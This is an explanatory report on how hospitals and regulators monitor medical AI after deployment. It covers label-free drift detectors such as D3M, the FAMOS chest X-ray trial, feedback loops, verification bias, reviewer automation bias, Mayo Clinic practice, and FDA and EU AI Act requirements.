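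Developers can also measure disagreement among several models that all fit the original data. For example, two models of the risk of dying in hospital might both be trained on patients under 53. One predicts that risk rises steadily with age, and the other that it rises ever faster. They give nearly the same answers for patients aged 40 but very different ones for patients aged 85. This disagreement shows that the training data don't determine how risk changes at older ages, so neither model is safe to rely on for older patients. This method works only if models that fit the same data differ where they are likely to be wrong. It fails when they all make the same mistake, for instance because a rare cancer was mislabelled as harmless in the training data.

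### D3M, a monitor based on disagreement

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) developed a monitor of this kind, called D3M, in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*. D3M relies on the fact that if the deployed model gets worse on new patients, it must disagree with the true rule for diagnosing patients more often than before. Nobody knows that rule, but it fits the original data. So if no model that fits the original data disagrees with the deployed one more often than before, the deployed one can't have got worse.

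D3M works in three stages:

1. **Training.** Developers train a neural network whose last layer holds a range of plausible values instead of fixed ones. Averaging over the range gives the AI's answer. Random draws from it give alternative answers.
2. **Calibration.** D3M takes a batch of familiar cases, say 50, that the network did not train on. It draws 5,000 alternative sets of answers and records how many cases the most contrary set answers differently from the AI. It repeats this with 1,000 batches. Suppose that number is 14 or lower in 90% of the batches.
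3. **Deployment.** D3M does the same with 50 new cases. If the most contrary set differs on 19 of them, well above 14, it raises an alarm.

The hospital doesn't need the right answers for the new cases, and it doesn't have to store the training data, which may contain other patients' records. By design, about one batch in ten will set off the alarm even if nothing has changed.

In practice, D3M is closer to confidence monitoring than its logic suggests. It draws each alternative answer at random from the network's own probabilities, independently for each case. If the network assigns a 99% probability to an answer, the draw will rarely produce a different one. A network that assigns high probabilities to wrong answers will therefore produce little disagreement.

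There is no working proof of the converse of D3M's logic, which is that more disagreement means lower accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues prove it only for cases where disagreement rises by at least twice a certain bound on the difference between the old and new data. But another inequality in the same proof shows that disagreement cannot rise by more than the bound itself, so the result covers no realistic case. Evidence for the value of a D3M alarm therefore has to come from experiments.

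The main experiments used three public datasets on which models are known to do worse after a change. One contains heart disease records, with training data from Cleveland and Hungary and new data from Switzerland and Long Beach. Another contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, which researchers later collected again from scratch. The third contains lymph node slides from different hospitals. The table gives the share of batches of 50 new cases that set off an alarm, for D3M and five of its seven rivals:

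| Method | What it measures | Heart disease | Photographs | Lymph nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD-D | Distance between old and new inputs | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| Classifier two-sample test | Whether a model can tell old from new | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| BBSD | Change in the AI's outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Deep Ensemble | Change in the confidence of several networks | 64% | 68% | 82% |
| Detectron | Disagreement, with retraining on new cases | 82% | 83% | 96% |
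| D3M | Disagreement, without retraining | 69% | 74% | 99% |

The photographs are the most informative test. Models do slightly worse on the new photographs, but these look much like the old ones, so methods that compare inputs raised an alarm no more often than by chance. Methods based on confidence or disagreement flagged most of these batches. Detectron did better than D3M on two of the three datasets, but it needs the original training data and has to retrain models during monitoring.

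D3M's results also depend heavily on batch size. With 10 cases per batch, it caught 38% to 40% of the changed batches of heart records and photographs, and with 200 it caught 99%. With 50, its results on the heart records had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs, so a hospital that set D3M up once could get a monitor that is much better or much worse than average.

Two choices by Nguyen and colleagues make these figures look better than a hospital should expect. They repeated the experiment until they had ten runs in which D3M's false-alarm rate on familiar data was below 10%, and kept only those. A hospital can make the same check before deployment, because it has familiar cases. But they also chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected the decline, which a hospital can't do before the decline has happened.

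### Whether an alarm means lower accuracy

Accuracy had fallen in all three datasets, so these tests can't show how often an alarm is false. Nguyen and colleagues also ran a more useful test on records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. They trained a model on admissions up to 2017 to predict death within 14 days, then ran it on each half-year from 2018 to 2021. The model's accuracy barely fell, even during the pandemic, so nearly every alarm was false. D3M raised few alarms, fewer than the rival methods.

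The researchers then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with a growing share of patients over 85, whose death rate was almost ten times as high. Accuracy fell clearly, and every method raised an alarm. The other methods had also raised alarms more often than D3M when accuracy had not fallen. These results come from one set of hospitals, and few services will see a change as drastic as this shift in age.

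Even a good monitor will give mostly false alarms if real declines are rare. Suppose a monitor catches 74% of declines, as D3M did on the photographs, and gives a false alarm in 10% of normal months. If accuracy really falls in one month out of 24, about three alarms in four will be false.

Staff therefore need a quick way to investigate an alarm. Leest and colleagues give the example of an online shop whose younger customers suddenly seem to visit fewer pages. The shop may have advertised to older people, in which case nothing is wrong. A competitor may have started a sale, and the shop may need to retrain its model. Or someone may have changed the format of the data, and an engineer has to repair it. The statistics look the same in all three cases. A hospital could narrow down the causes with a dated log of scanner replacements, software updates, new clinics and changes in guidelines.

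There is little other evidence on how well these indirect signals track accuracy in real services. Naveed and colleagues list validating them as one of six directions for future work on monitoring.

### The FAMOS trial run on chest X-rays

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* shows how label-free monitoring might work in hospitals. Some of its authors work for Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform used in the study. The researchers ran 898 past chest X-rays from one NHS trust and 564 from another through two commercial AI products, as if the products were in use. The platform analysed each X-ray inside the hospital and shared only summary statistics outside the trust.

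The researchers didn't add any faults or artificial shifts, and nobody checked whether either AI was right, so the study can show that the platform runs, but not how often it would catch a decline. Its results on inputs and outputs cover only the first trust, because the platform deleted the other trust's raw data after 30 days, before the researchers extracted it.

The platform monitored its inputs by turning each X-ray into a list of numbers and measuring how far it lay from the average X-ray. It used Hotelling's *T*², a distance that allows for the normal spread of each number. The platform flagged 78 of the 898 X-rays, and the researchers report that 90% of these had real quality problems. Their breakdown covers 66 X-rays. The patient was badly positioned in 43, 16 showed an implant or medical device, and 12 showed an artefact, with some X-rays counted in more than one group.

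This is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers set the threshold so that slightly under a tenth of X-rays would exceed it, and the platform flagged 78 of 898 (8.7%), so it would have flagged about as many if every image had been perfect. The sampling plan also called for at least 383 X-rays with visible artefacts, so many of the unflagged X-rays may have had similar problems. To show that the flags are useful, the researchers would have to check a sample of unflagged X-rays too.

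The platform monitored outputs with a cumulative-sum chart for each finding an AI could report, such as a mass or a calcified artery. Each chart adjusted for the patient's age and sex and was designed to detect a doubling or halving of the odds that the AI would report the finding. One AI began to report one finding more often and two less often, and the other began to report one finding more often. These four signals could all be due to chance, because each chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm and the researchers did not correct for the number of charts. If the two AIs together covered 40 findings, each with one chart for increases and one for decreases, about four false alarms would be expected.

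### Why a pure concept shift is invisible

No label-free method can detect a change in the right answer if nothing else changes. Two scans are enough to show why. In January, a medical body decides that growths like the one in scan B need treatment after all:

| | AI's answer in both months | Right answer in December | Right answer in January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan A | Recall | Recall | Recall |
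| Scan B | Clear | Clear | Recall |

If the service receives the same two kinds of scan in the same proportions in both months, the AI's accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. A label-free method uses only the scans and the AI's answers, its confidence or its disagreement with other models. All of these are identical in December and January, so the method is equally likely to raise the alarm in both months, even with a larger sample or a better statistic. If it has an 80% chance of raising the alarm in January, it also had an 80% chance in December, when nothing was wrong.

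D3M has the same limit. It assumes that the true rule fits the original data, and after a concept shift the new rule does not.

Few concept shifts are this pure. The pandemic changed both the patients and what their symptoms meant, so a hospital that monitored only inputs would still have noticed a change. Staff can also learn of a new guideline by reading it. And if a radiologist judges scans without seeing the AI's answers, she will disagree with the AI more often once she starts applying the new rule. That increase would reveal the shift because her verdicts are a source of right answers.

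### When treatment prevents the predicted outcome

Right answers can also mislead when people act on the AI's predictions. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, study an AI that predicts which patients will have to return to hospital within 30 days. Clinicians can book an early follow-up appointment for high-risk patients. If the appointment prevents a patient's return, the AI's correct prediction will look wrong.

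Suppose the AI flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 40 of them would return if nobody did anything. Clinicians book appointments for 80 of the 100, without regard to who looks sickest, and an appointment halves a patient's risk. Of those 80 patients, 16 return, along with 8 of the other 20. Only 24% of the flags appear to be right, compared with 40% if nobody had been given an appointment.

The AI also appears to miss fewer patients than it does. Suppose 45 of the 900 patients it cleared would return without intervention. If clinicians notice 20 of them and prevent 10 of those returns, the AI appears to have missed 35 patients instead of 45.

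The apparent figures also change when clinicians change their habits. If they come to trust the AI and book appointments for all 100 flagged patients, only 20 return, and the share of correct flags seems to fall from 24% to 20%. A hospital that relied on this figure might withdraw the AI when it was helping most. If clinicians lost interest and booked no appointments, the share would rise to 40%, and the AI would seem to have improved. Clinicians' responses can also make the AI look more accurate than it is. Feng and colleagues note that a hospital may be more likely to readmit an emergency patient because the AI had rated her as high-risk, which makes the prediction come true.

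One remedy is to look only at patients who received no extra treatment. In the example, 8 of the 20 flagged patients without an appointment returned, which gives the correct 40%. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows that this works if clinicians chose whom to treat using only the AI's score and other recorded facts, and the monitor compares patients who are alike in those respects. If clinicians instead chose the patients who looked sickest, the 20 left over would be healthier than their scores suggest. The monitor then cannot measure the true rate, but it can still detect a change in it if clinicians keep choosing in the same way.

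Clinicians who suspect that the AI has got worse may start to rely more on their own judgement. In a simulation where clinicians changed how they chose just as the AI declined, the chance of detecting the decline dropped by 30%.

Too much trust in the AI can also hide a decline. In another simulation, clinicians treated nearly everyone whose predicted risk was above 50%, which left almost no untreated patients in that group. The monitor then took much longer to detect errors that occurred mainly in high-risk patients, but trust made little difference when the errors affected high- and low-risk patients alike.

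Feng and colleagues also tried their method on real records, with a calculator that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The method raised an alarm during the pandemic for a version of the calculator that nobody updated. A version that they retrained continually remained well calibrated.

The 2023 study compared six ways of monitoring the readmission AI and a naive method that used the recorded outcomes without correcting them. In 12 simulated situations, the naive method was sometimes the fastest to detect a decline and sometimes among the slowest. It was fastest when risk changed for every patient, but partly because the appointments had already lowered the apparent share of correct flags before the decline began.

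The most reliable method checked whether the AI's predicted risks were more extreme than the true rates in any group of patients. It worked about equally well whether clinicians chose whom to treat or the researchers assigned treatment at random. A hospital with good records may therefore not need to randomise treatment. But the method assumes that clinicians have no unrecorded reasons for their choices, which a hospital can't verify. An alarm may also mean only that the AI was never well calibrated for some small group.

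### Withholding the AI's advice

If clinicians treat almost every patient the AI flags, the hospital can withhold the AI's advice for a random share of patients. The AI still scores these patients, but clinicians don't see the scores, so the scores don't affect treatment. The hospital can then compare the hidden scores with the patients' outcomes. It also learns how well its clinicians do without the AI, which helps show whether they have lost skill.

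Hiding flags means that some patients miss out on useful advice. In the readmission example, the AI flags 100 patients in each batch of 1,000. If the hospital sees one batch a month and hides 10 of the 100 flags, it would need about 140 hidden flags, or 14 months, to notice that the share of correct predictions had fallen from 40% to 30%. If clinicians did not book appointments for these patients without the flags, roughly 17 to 23 extra patients would return to hospital over that time.

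Feng and colleagues mention this option only for situations "when it is deemed ethical". It is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether the advice helps, because patients without it may be no worse off. It is much harder to defend for a system like TREWS, a sepsis alert. Feng and colleagues cite research in which TREWS reduced deaths in hospital and led clinicians to order antibiotics sooner. Withholding such an alert for even a few patients could kill someone. A hospital using one would do better to rely on records of untreated patients and accept that it may take longer to notice a decline.

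### When reviewers see the AI's answer

An expert who reviews the AI's decisions may agree with too many of them. Suppose the AI errs in 4% of cases and reviewers who can see its answer miss half of the errors. In 500 reviews, they will report about 10 of the 20 errors, so the AI's error rate will appear to be 2%.

If reviewers have always missed half of the errors, the service can still detect a decline, but more slowly. A doubling of the error rate from 2% to 4% will look like a doubling from 1% to 2%, which takes about 790 reviews to detect instead of 390. The problem is worse if reviewers become less careful as the AI declines. If they used to catch every error and now catch half, the true error rate can double from 2% to 4% while the reported rate stays at 2%, so a chart of reported errors won't show the decline.

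Something like this may have happened at the second trust in the FAMOS study, where four junior radiologists reviewed X-rays over ten sessions and accepted or rejected the AI's output. They accepted about 70% of outputs at the start and 83% by the end, as estimated by a statistical model. The first trust, where four experienced radiographers did the reviews, showed no such trend. The abstract suggests that the rise reflects growing automation bias, but the full paper is worded more cautiously, because without right answers nobody can tell whether the radiologists had stopped checking or had learned that the AI was usually right. No individual reader's change was large enough to set off an alarm, and one reader at the second trust accepted fewer outputs over time.

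Blind review removes this distortion, but it costs a complete extra reading and still misses the errors that the expert and the AI share.

A service that can't make every review blind can still measure how much the AI's answers sway its reviewers. It can hide those answers in a random half of the reviews and compare the error rates reported in the two halves. It needs about 900 reviews in each half to reliably distinguish an error rate of 4% from one of 2%. Or it can plant known errors among the cases. If reviewers catch 25 of 50 planted errors, the service can roughly double their reported error rate to account for the errors they miss, although planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. The service must ensure that no planted error reaches a patient.

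Blind review must not deprive a patient of a warning the AI has given. If the AI has marked a tumour and the blind reviewer misses it, someone has to compare the two answers before the case is closed. The safety net in German breast screening did this by showing the alert only after the radiologist had judged the scan normal. If the review happens after the decision has taken effect, the service also has to contact any patient whose result was wrong, and should budget for that from the start.

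### When nobody tests the cleared cases

The AI's answer often determines who gets the test that would show whether it was right. Statisticians call the resulting distortion verification bias, and Feng and colleagues trace work on it back to a 1983 paper on diagnostic tests.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 skin lesions, 600 are cancers. The AI flags 540 of the cancers and misses 60, so its true sensitivity is 90%. Surgeons biopsy every lesion it flags, but only 3 of the 60 missed cancers are diagnosed within the year. The records therefore contain 543 cancers, of which the AI caught 540, so its apparent sensitivity is 99.4%. If the AI declines and misses 120 of the 600 cancers, and 6 of those are diagnosed within the year, its true sensitivity falls to 80%, but its apparent sensitivity falls only to 98.8% (480 of 486).

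The number of cancers found is a better clue, since it falls from 543 to 486. But it could also fall that much because fewer people had cancer that year.

The direct remedy is to test a random share of the cleared cases. If the AI cleared 6,000 lesions and the service biopsied one in ten, it would expect to find 6 of the 60 missed cancers, and could multiply the number found by ten to estimate the total. But that would mean about 600 biopsies, nearly all of non-cancerous lesions, which few doctors or patients would accept. A dermatologist could examine the patients without that harm, but she may miss some of the same cancers as the AI, so the estimate of the AI's performance would still be too favourable. For tests that carry little risk, such as a second reading of an existing scan, the only serious objection is the cost.

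The service can instead link its records to later diagnoses, for example in a national cancer register. This requires no extra tests and covers every patient the AI cleared, including those nobody would have chosen for review. However, it requires permission to combine medical records, and it loses track of people who move abroad. A cancer that appears two years later may not have been visible in the original image, so experts have to re-examine the image before counting the cancer as a miss.

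Linkage can protect later patients only if the service can work out what went wrong, so the service must keep the AI's answer, its score and the software version for every case until follow-up ends. The FAMOS platform kept its raw data for 30 days, which would be far too short.

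## What organisations monitor in practice and what regulators ask

Few organisations have published how they monitor AI in service. The most detailed account comes from a hospital group that builds its own systems. Most of the problems it reports are missing outputs, which are much easier to notice than a loss of accuracy.

### Seventeen algorithms at the Mayo Clinic

The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, uses 17 of its own algorithms in radiology. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the clinic has monitored them, mainly since the spring of 2024. Twelve of the algorithms outline organs or other structures on a scan, often to measure them, and five process images, for example by removing noise. Hardly any of them judge whether a patient has a disease, so they are not second reviewers like an AI that reads mammograms. Their mistakes are also easier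 to see, because a radiologist can tell when an outline misses half a kidney, whereas a scan with an overlooked tumour looks like any other cleared scan.

Software alerts IT staff every day to crashes and high memory use. Each week the team looks at how often each algorithm ran and failed, and whether the scanner settings or the mix of patients has changed. Once a year it reviews each algorithm in full and asks users what they think of it. Use is hard to measure. The algorithms run automatically on suitable scans, so the number of runs overstates how many results anyone needed. Counting clicks misses some use, because radiologists can use a result without clicking on it.

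The team gets the right answers from corrections that people make in their ordinary work. Radiologists can accept, reject or send back the output of four algorithms, and imaging specialists check the outlines from another four before clinicians use them. The team keeps the corrected outlines for three algorithms and can measure how closely the AI's outlines match them. Somebody also looks at the output of the remaining nine, but the system records no verdict, so the team learns of an error only if a user reports it. Collecting corrections this way takes little extra work, but the person making them has already seen the AI's outline and may let small errors pass, as in any review that isn't blind.

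Cook and colleagues describe four problems that monitoring brought to light:

| What the team noticed | Cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm that traces nerve fibres stopped running | The name attached to a type of scan had changed | New rules for sending scans to it |
| An algorithm that outlines organs near the prostate stopped running | A change in the hospital's computer systems | Retired it, since another model could do the job |
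| Clicks on body-composition results rose sharply | A new user was clicking on results they didn't need | Clearer training material |
| An algorithm that outlines arteries failed more and more often | New CT scanners produced images too large for it | Excluded large images and developed a new model |

The case of the artery algorithm is the closest to drift, because a new scanner changed the images it received. Its monthly failure rate rose through much of 2024, but the running average stayed below 5% and hid the rise. Users reported individual failures that seemed unrelated, and the team found the cause only at the annual review. When the algorithm failed, specialists had to draw the arteries by hand, and the median turnaround was 44 minutes instead of 19.

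Monitoring did not find that any of these algorithms had kept running while its results became less accurate. This may never have happened at Mayo, or this kind of monitoring may not catch it. Low volumes would make such a decline hard to detect. One algorithm accounts for nearly four fifths of the 10,000 or so weekly runs, and three others run only three or four times a week. At four runs a week, collecting the 390 reviews needed to notice that a 2% error rate had doubled would take almost two years.

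Simple counts are still useful. A weekly comparison of the number of women screened with the number of scans processed would have revealed the coding error in Scotland that kept 29% of eligible mammograms from the AI. Before 2024, Mayo's radiologists often had to tell the team that results were missing.

Cook and colleagues do not report how much money or staff time the monitoring takes. The monitoring involves programmers, IT staff, imaging specialists and a steering committee, which a small hospital is unlikely to have.

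### What 16 radiologists said

Chow and colleagues invited 36 radiologists interested in AI to an interview in 2024. Sixteen accepted, ten in Europe and six in the United States. Ten of the 16 were not monitoring any AI, largely because many of their projects were still being tested. Much of what they described was therefore how they had evaluated an AI before using it.

Only one radiologist described automatic checking, in which software extracts the diagnosis from each written report and compares it with the AI's answer. Elsewhere, radiologists saved the AI's mistakes to a shared folder or reported them through a form. Some systems have a button for agreeing or disagreeing with the AI, but one radiologist said "you often click the errors rather than the normals." A hospital can't tell from such reports how many errors the AI made in total.

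The most common complaint was a lack of time. One radiologist had done the work unpaid. Others said that nobody had defined what counts as an adverse event caused by AI, or that patients' ethnicity was too poorly recorded to check whether the AI worked equally well across ethnic groups. Help from vendors varied, and one radiologist had received no advice on monitoring.

Interviews like these are good evidence that an obstacle exists and of how it gets in the way, but poor evidence of how common it is. The interviewer worked for a radiology AI company and already knew nine of the participants, and radiologists who speak or publish about AI probably work in hospitals that are ahead of the rest. A 2022 survey that Chow and colleagues cite has a larger sample, though it is old for a field that changes this fast. Of its 185 respondents, 58.4% did not compare the AI's diagnoses with the radiologist's.

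### Hospitals' answers to surveys

The US health department's technology policy office, ASTP (2025), reports that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Most of these tools estimate a patient's risk or help with billing and scheduling. *Are hospitals actually using AI?* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that 82% of hospitals using them had checked their accuracy, 74% had checked for bias, and 79% monitored them after installation.

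A hospital can count towards the last figure by monitoring only a few of its models. ASTP notes that fewer hospitals evaluated all or most of them. Suppose 100 hospitals use ten models each. If 40 monitor all ten and 39 monitor only two, 79% of hospitals monitor their AI, but more than half of the 1,000 models go unmonitored.

An earlier study in *Health Affairs*, summarised by Healthcare Dive, reported lower figures. Among hospitals with predictive models, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested them locally for bias. Progress probably explains only part of the gap between 61% and 82%, because the lower figure counts only tests on local data.

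Hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to run such tests, but poorer hospitals may need them more. Chow and colleagues cite a review which found that most of the American patient groups used to train medical deep-learning systems came from California, Massachusetts and New York. A small hospital in another state therefore has a strong reason to test an AI on its own patients, even though it has little money to do so.

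Hospitals have an obvious reason to say that they monitor their AI, so the 21% that reported no monitoring is probably an underestimate. The survey also can't show whether the monitoring works. One hospital may count a monthly blind review as monitoring, and another may count a dashboard that nobody opens. To find out, researchers would have to inspect the hospitals' records, or introduce a fault deliberately and see which hospitals detect it.

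### The NIST workshops

There is even less evidence from outside health care. The broadest source is the report by Rao and colleagues for the US standards institute NIST, which draws on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025. More than 200 people took part, from AI companies, universities, firms that use AI and government departments. The report mainly concerns generative AI and records gaps, obstacles and open questions, but sets no binding standard.

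On drift, participants asked how to tell when a model has become stale, what baseline to compare it with, and how far performance should fall before somebody acts. They also said it was unclear what an organisation should do after finding an anomaly. According to the papers, right answers often arrive late, cost too much or never become available. Hospitals evidently have the same difficulties as other users of AI, but nobody outside medicine seems to have published figures like those from breast screening.

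Human factors, meaning how people use and respond to a system, took up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the literature. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the subject. Participants wanted to know who was using a system, how its users changed their habits, and what they could learn from existing usage data. One warned that people ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Feedback forms will therefore miss users with automation bias, even when response rates are high, because people who have stopped checking the AI's answers see nothing to complain about.

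The organisers took notes instead of recording the sessions, and they kept the comments anonymous. The report therefore can't show how many organisations have a given problem, or whether banks monitor AI better than hospitals do. One participant did say that finance has better-developed ways of finding signs of harm than other sectors.

### What the FDA has published

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that companies sell as a medical device. Manufacturers already have general duties to monitor their products after sale, but the FDA's more specific guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime has been a draft since January 2025. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes the draft's central advice, that manufacturers should generally have "a postmarket performance monitoring plan". Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize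 guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA now aims to finish it during the fiscal year that began this October. Even final FDA guidance is advice, and companies may meet the law in other ways.

The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (September 2025) is a list of questions. People sometimes mistake it for new rules, but its first paragraph states that it is neither draft nor final guidance. The agency asked how companies and hospitals detect drift, what prompts them to investigate, how they divide the work between experts and software, and how users' habits affect performance. It was especially interested in methods already in use on a large scale, which suggests that it didn't know of many.

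In August 2026 the FDA followed this with *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, another discussion paper without legal force. Comments are due by 19 October. Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Companies might have to repeat standard tests at intervals, have clinicians review a sample of outputs, and watch for falling performance. Lenz doubts the agency will make this trade, since it has been reluctant to do so for other devices. Lenz also thinks the monitoring duties may require new legal powers.

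The trade makes sense for errors that are common and quickly noticed, because they will show up in a modest sample. It is much riskier for rare, severe errors, because a sample of practical size would mostly miss them and patients would face an uncertain risk in the meantime.

Lenz also points out that current rules require manufacturers to retest a device when they change its design, but a generative AI's performance may drift without any distinct change. Chow and colleagues note that a company can now get FDA approval for a plan of future modifications and then make them without a new application. A hospital whose AI falls under such a plan needs the date of every update for its change log.

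### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 imposes firmer duties, but those for high-risk systems don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and some work in courts. The later date applies to AI in products that already need outside safety approval under other EU laws, including much of medical AI. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities have a later deadline. Until the duties apply, manufacturers of medical AI must still follow the EU's existing rules on monitoring medical devices after sale.

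Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice faults, override their output and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Awareness alone may not achieve much. The doctors in the Pakistani experiment had completed training meant to build this kind of awareness, and those who received flawed advice still did worse than the rest.

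The Act contains no general rule that a person must review every decision, so whether an AI may clear a mammogram alone is open to interpretation. Its strictest review requirement is for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. But both know what the system suggested, so they may well make the same mistake.

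Developers are mainly responsible for monitoring a system after sale. Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires them to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must appoint competent people to oversee it, monitor it according to the developer's instructions, and report serious incidents. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. For British breast screening, a suitable period would be more than three years, long enough to include the next screen.

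Neither the Act nor the FDA's discussion paper specifies how many cases someone must check or how large a decline should lead to action. Utah's plan for Doctronic is more specific and includes a monthly review of 5–10% of renewals.

### Who has the data and who has the duty

An organisation with a duty to monitor an AI often lacks the information it would need:

| | What it knows | Its main duty |
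|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Its own images, its staff's decisions and many later diagnoses | Patient care and, under the EU Act, oversight and logs |
| Company that sells the AI | Training data, updates and complaints from all its customers | Monitoring the product after sale |
| Developer of a language model inside the product | Changes to the model and faults in its servers | Few duties towards the hospital |
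| Cancer register | Cancers that other hospitals find, or that appear years later | None concerning the AI |

The Mayo Clinic avoids much of this problem because it built the algorithms, owns the scans and employs the people who correct the results. A hospital that buys an AI has the scans and corrections, but the vendor has the legal duty to follow the product's performance. To do that, the vendor needs patient data that hospitals' privacy rules may prevent it from seeing. One radiologist told Chow and colleagues that agreeing on what data to share was the biggest challenge in monitoring.

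Most of the radiologists thought that vendors and hospitals should share the responsibility. Several wanted hospitals to take on most of it, because hospitals owe patients a duty of care and vendors shouldn't be left to "mark their own homework". Two thought vendors should compensate hospitals for the work, since reporting errors helps a private company improve its product. Without some such agreement, a busy department has little incentive to send error reports.

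A company that sells a medical device built on another company's language model might not learn of a server fault like those at Anthropic until customers complained or the model's developer disclosed it. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) explains that the FDA's discussion paper would let the developer file information about the model with the agency, but the device company would still be responsible for showing that the device is safe and effective.

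Pooling reports from many hospitals would help detect rare errors. Suppose 100 hospitals use the same AI, and each learns of one missed cancer of an unusual type in a year. Each hospital would probably attribute its case to bad luck, but anyone who saw all 100 would recognise a pattern. The American College of Radiology has started a registry to monitor how well imaging AI performs across hospitals. Britain's Royal College of Radiologists also runs a registry, but it is voluntary. When Chow and colleagues wrote, it recorded only where AI was in use, not how well it performed.
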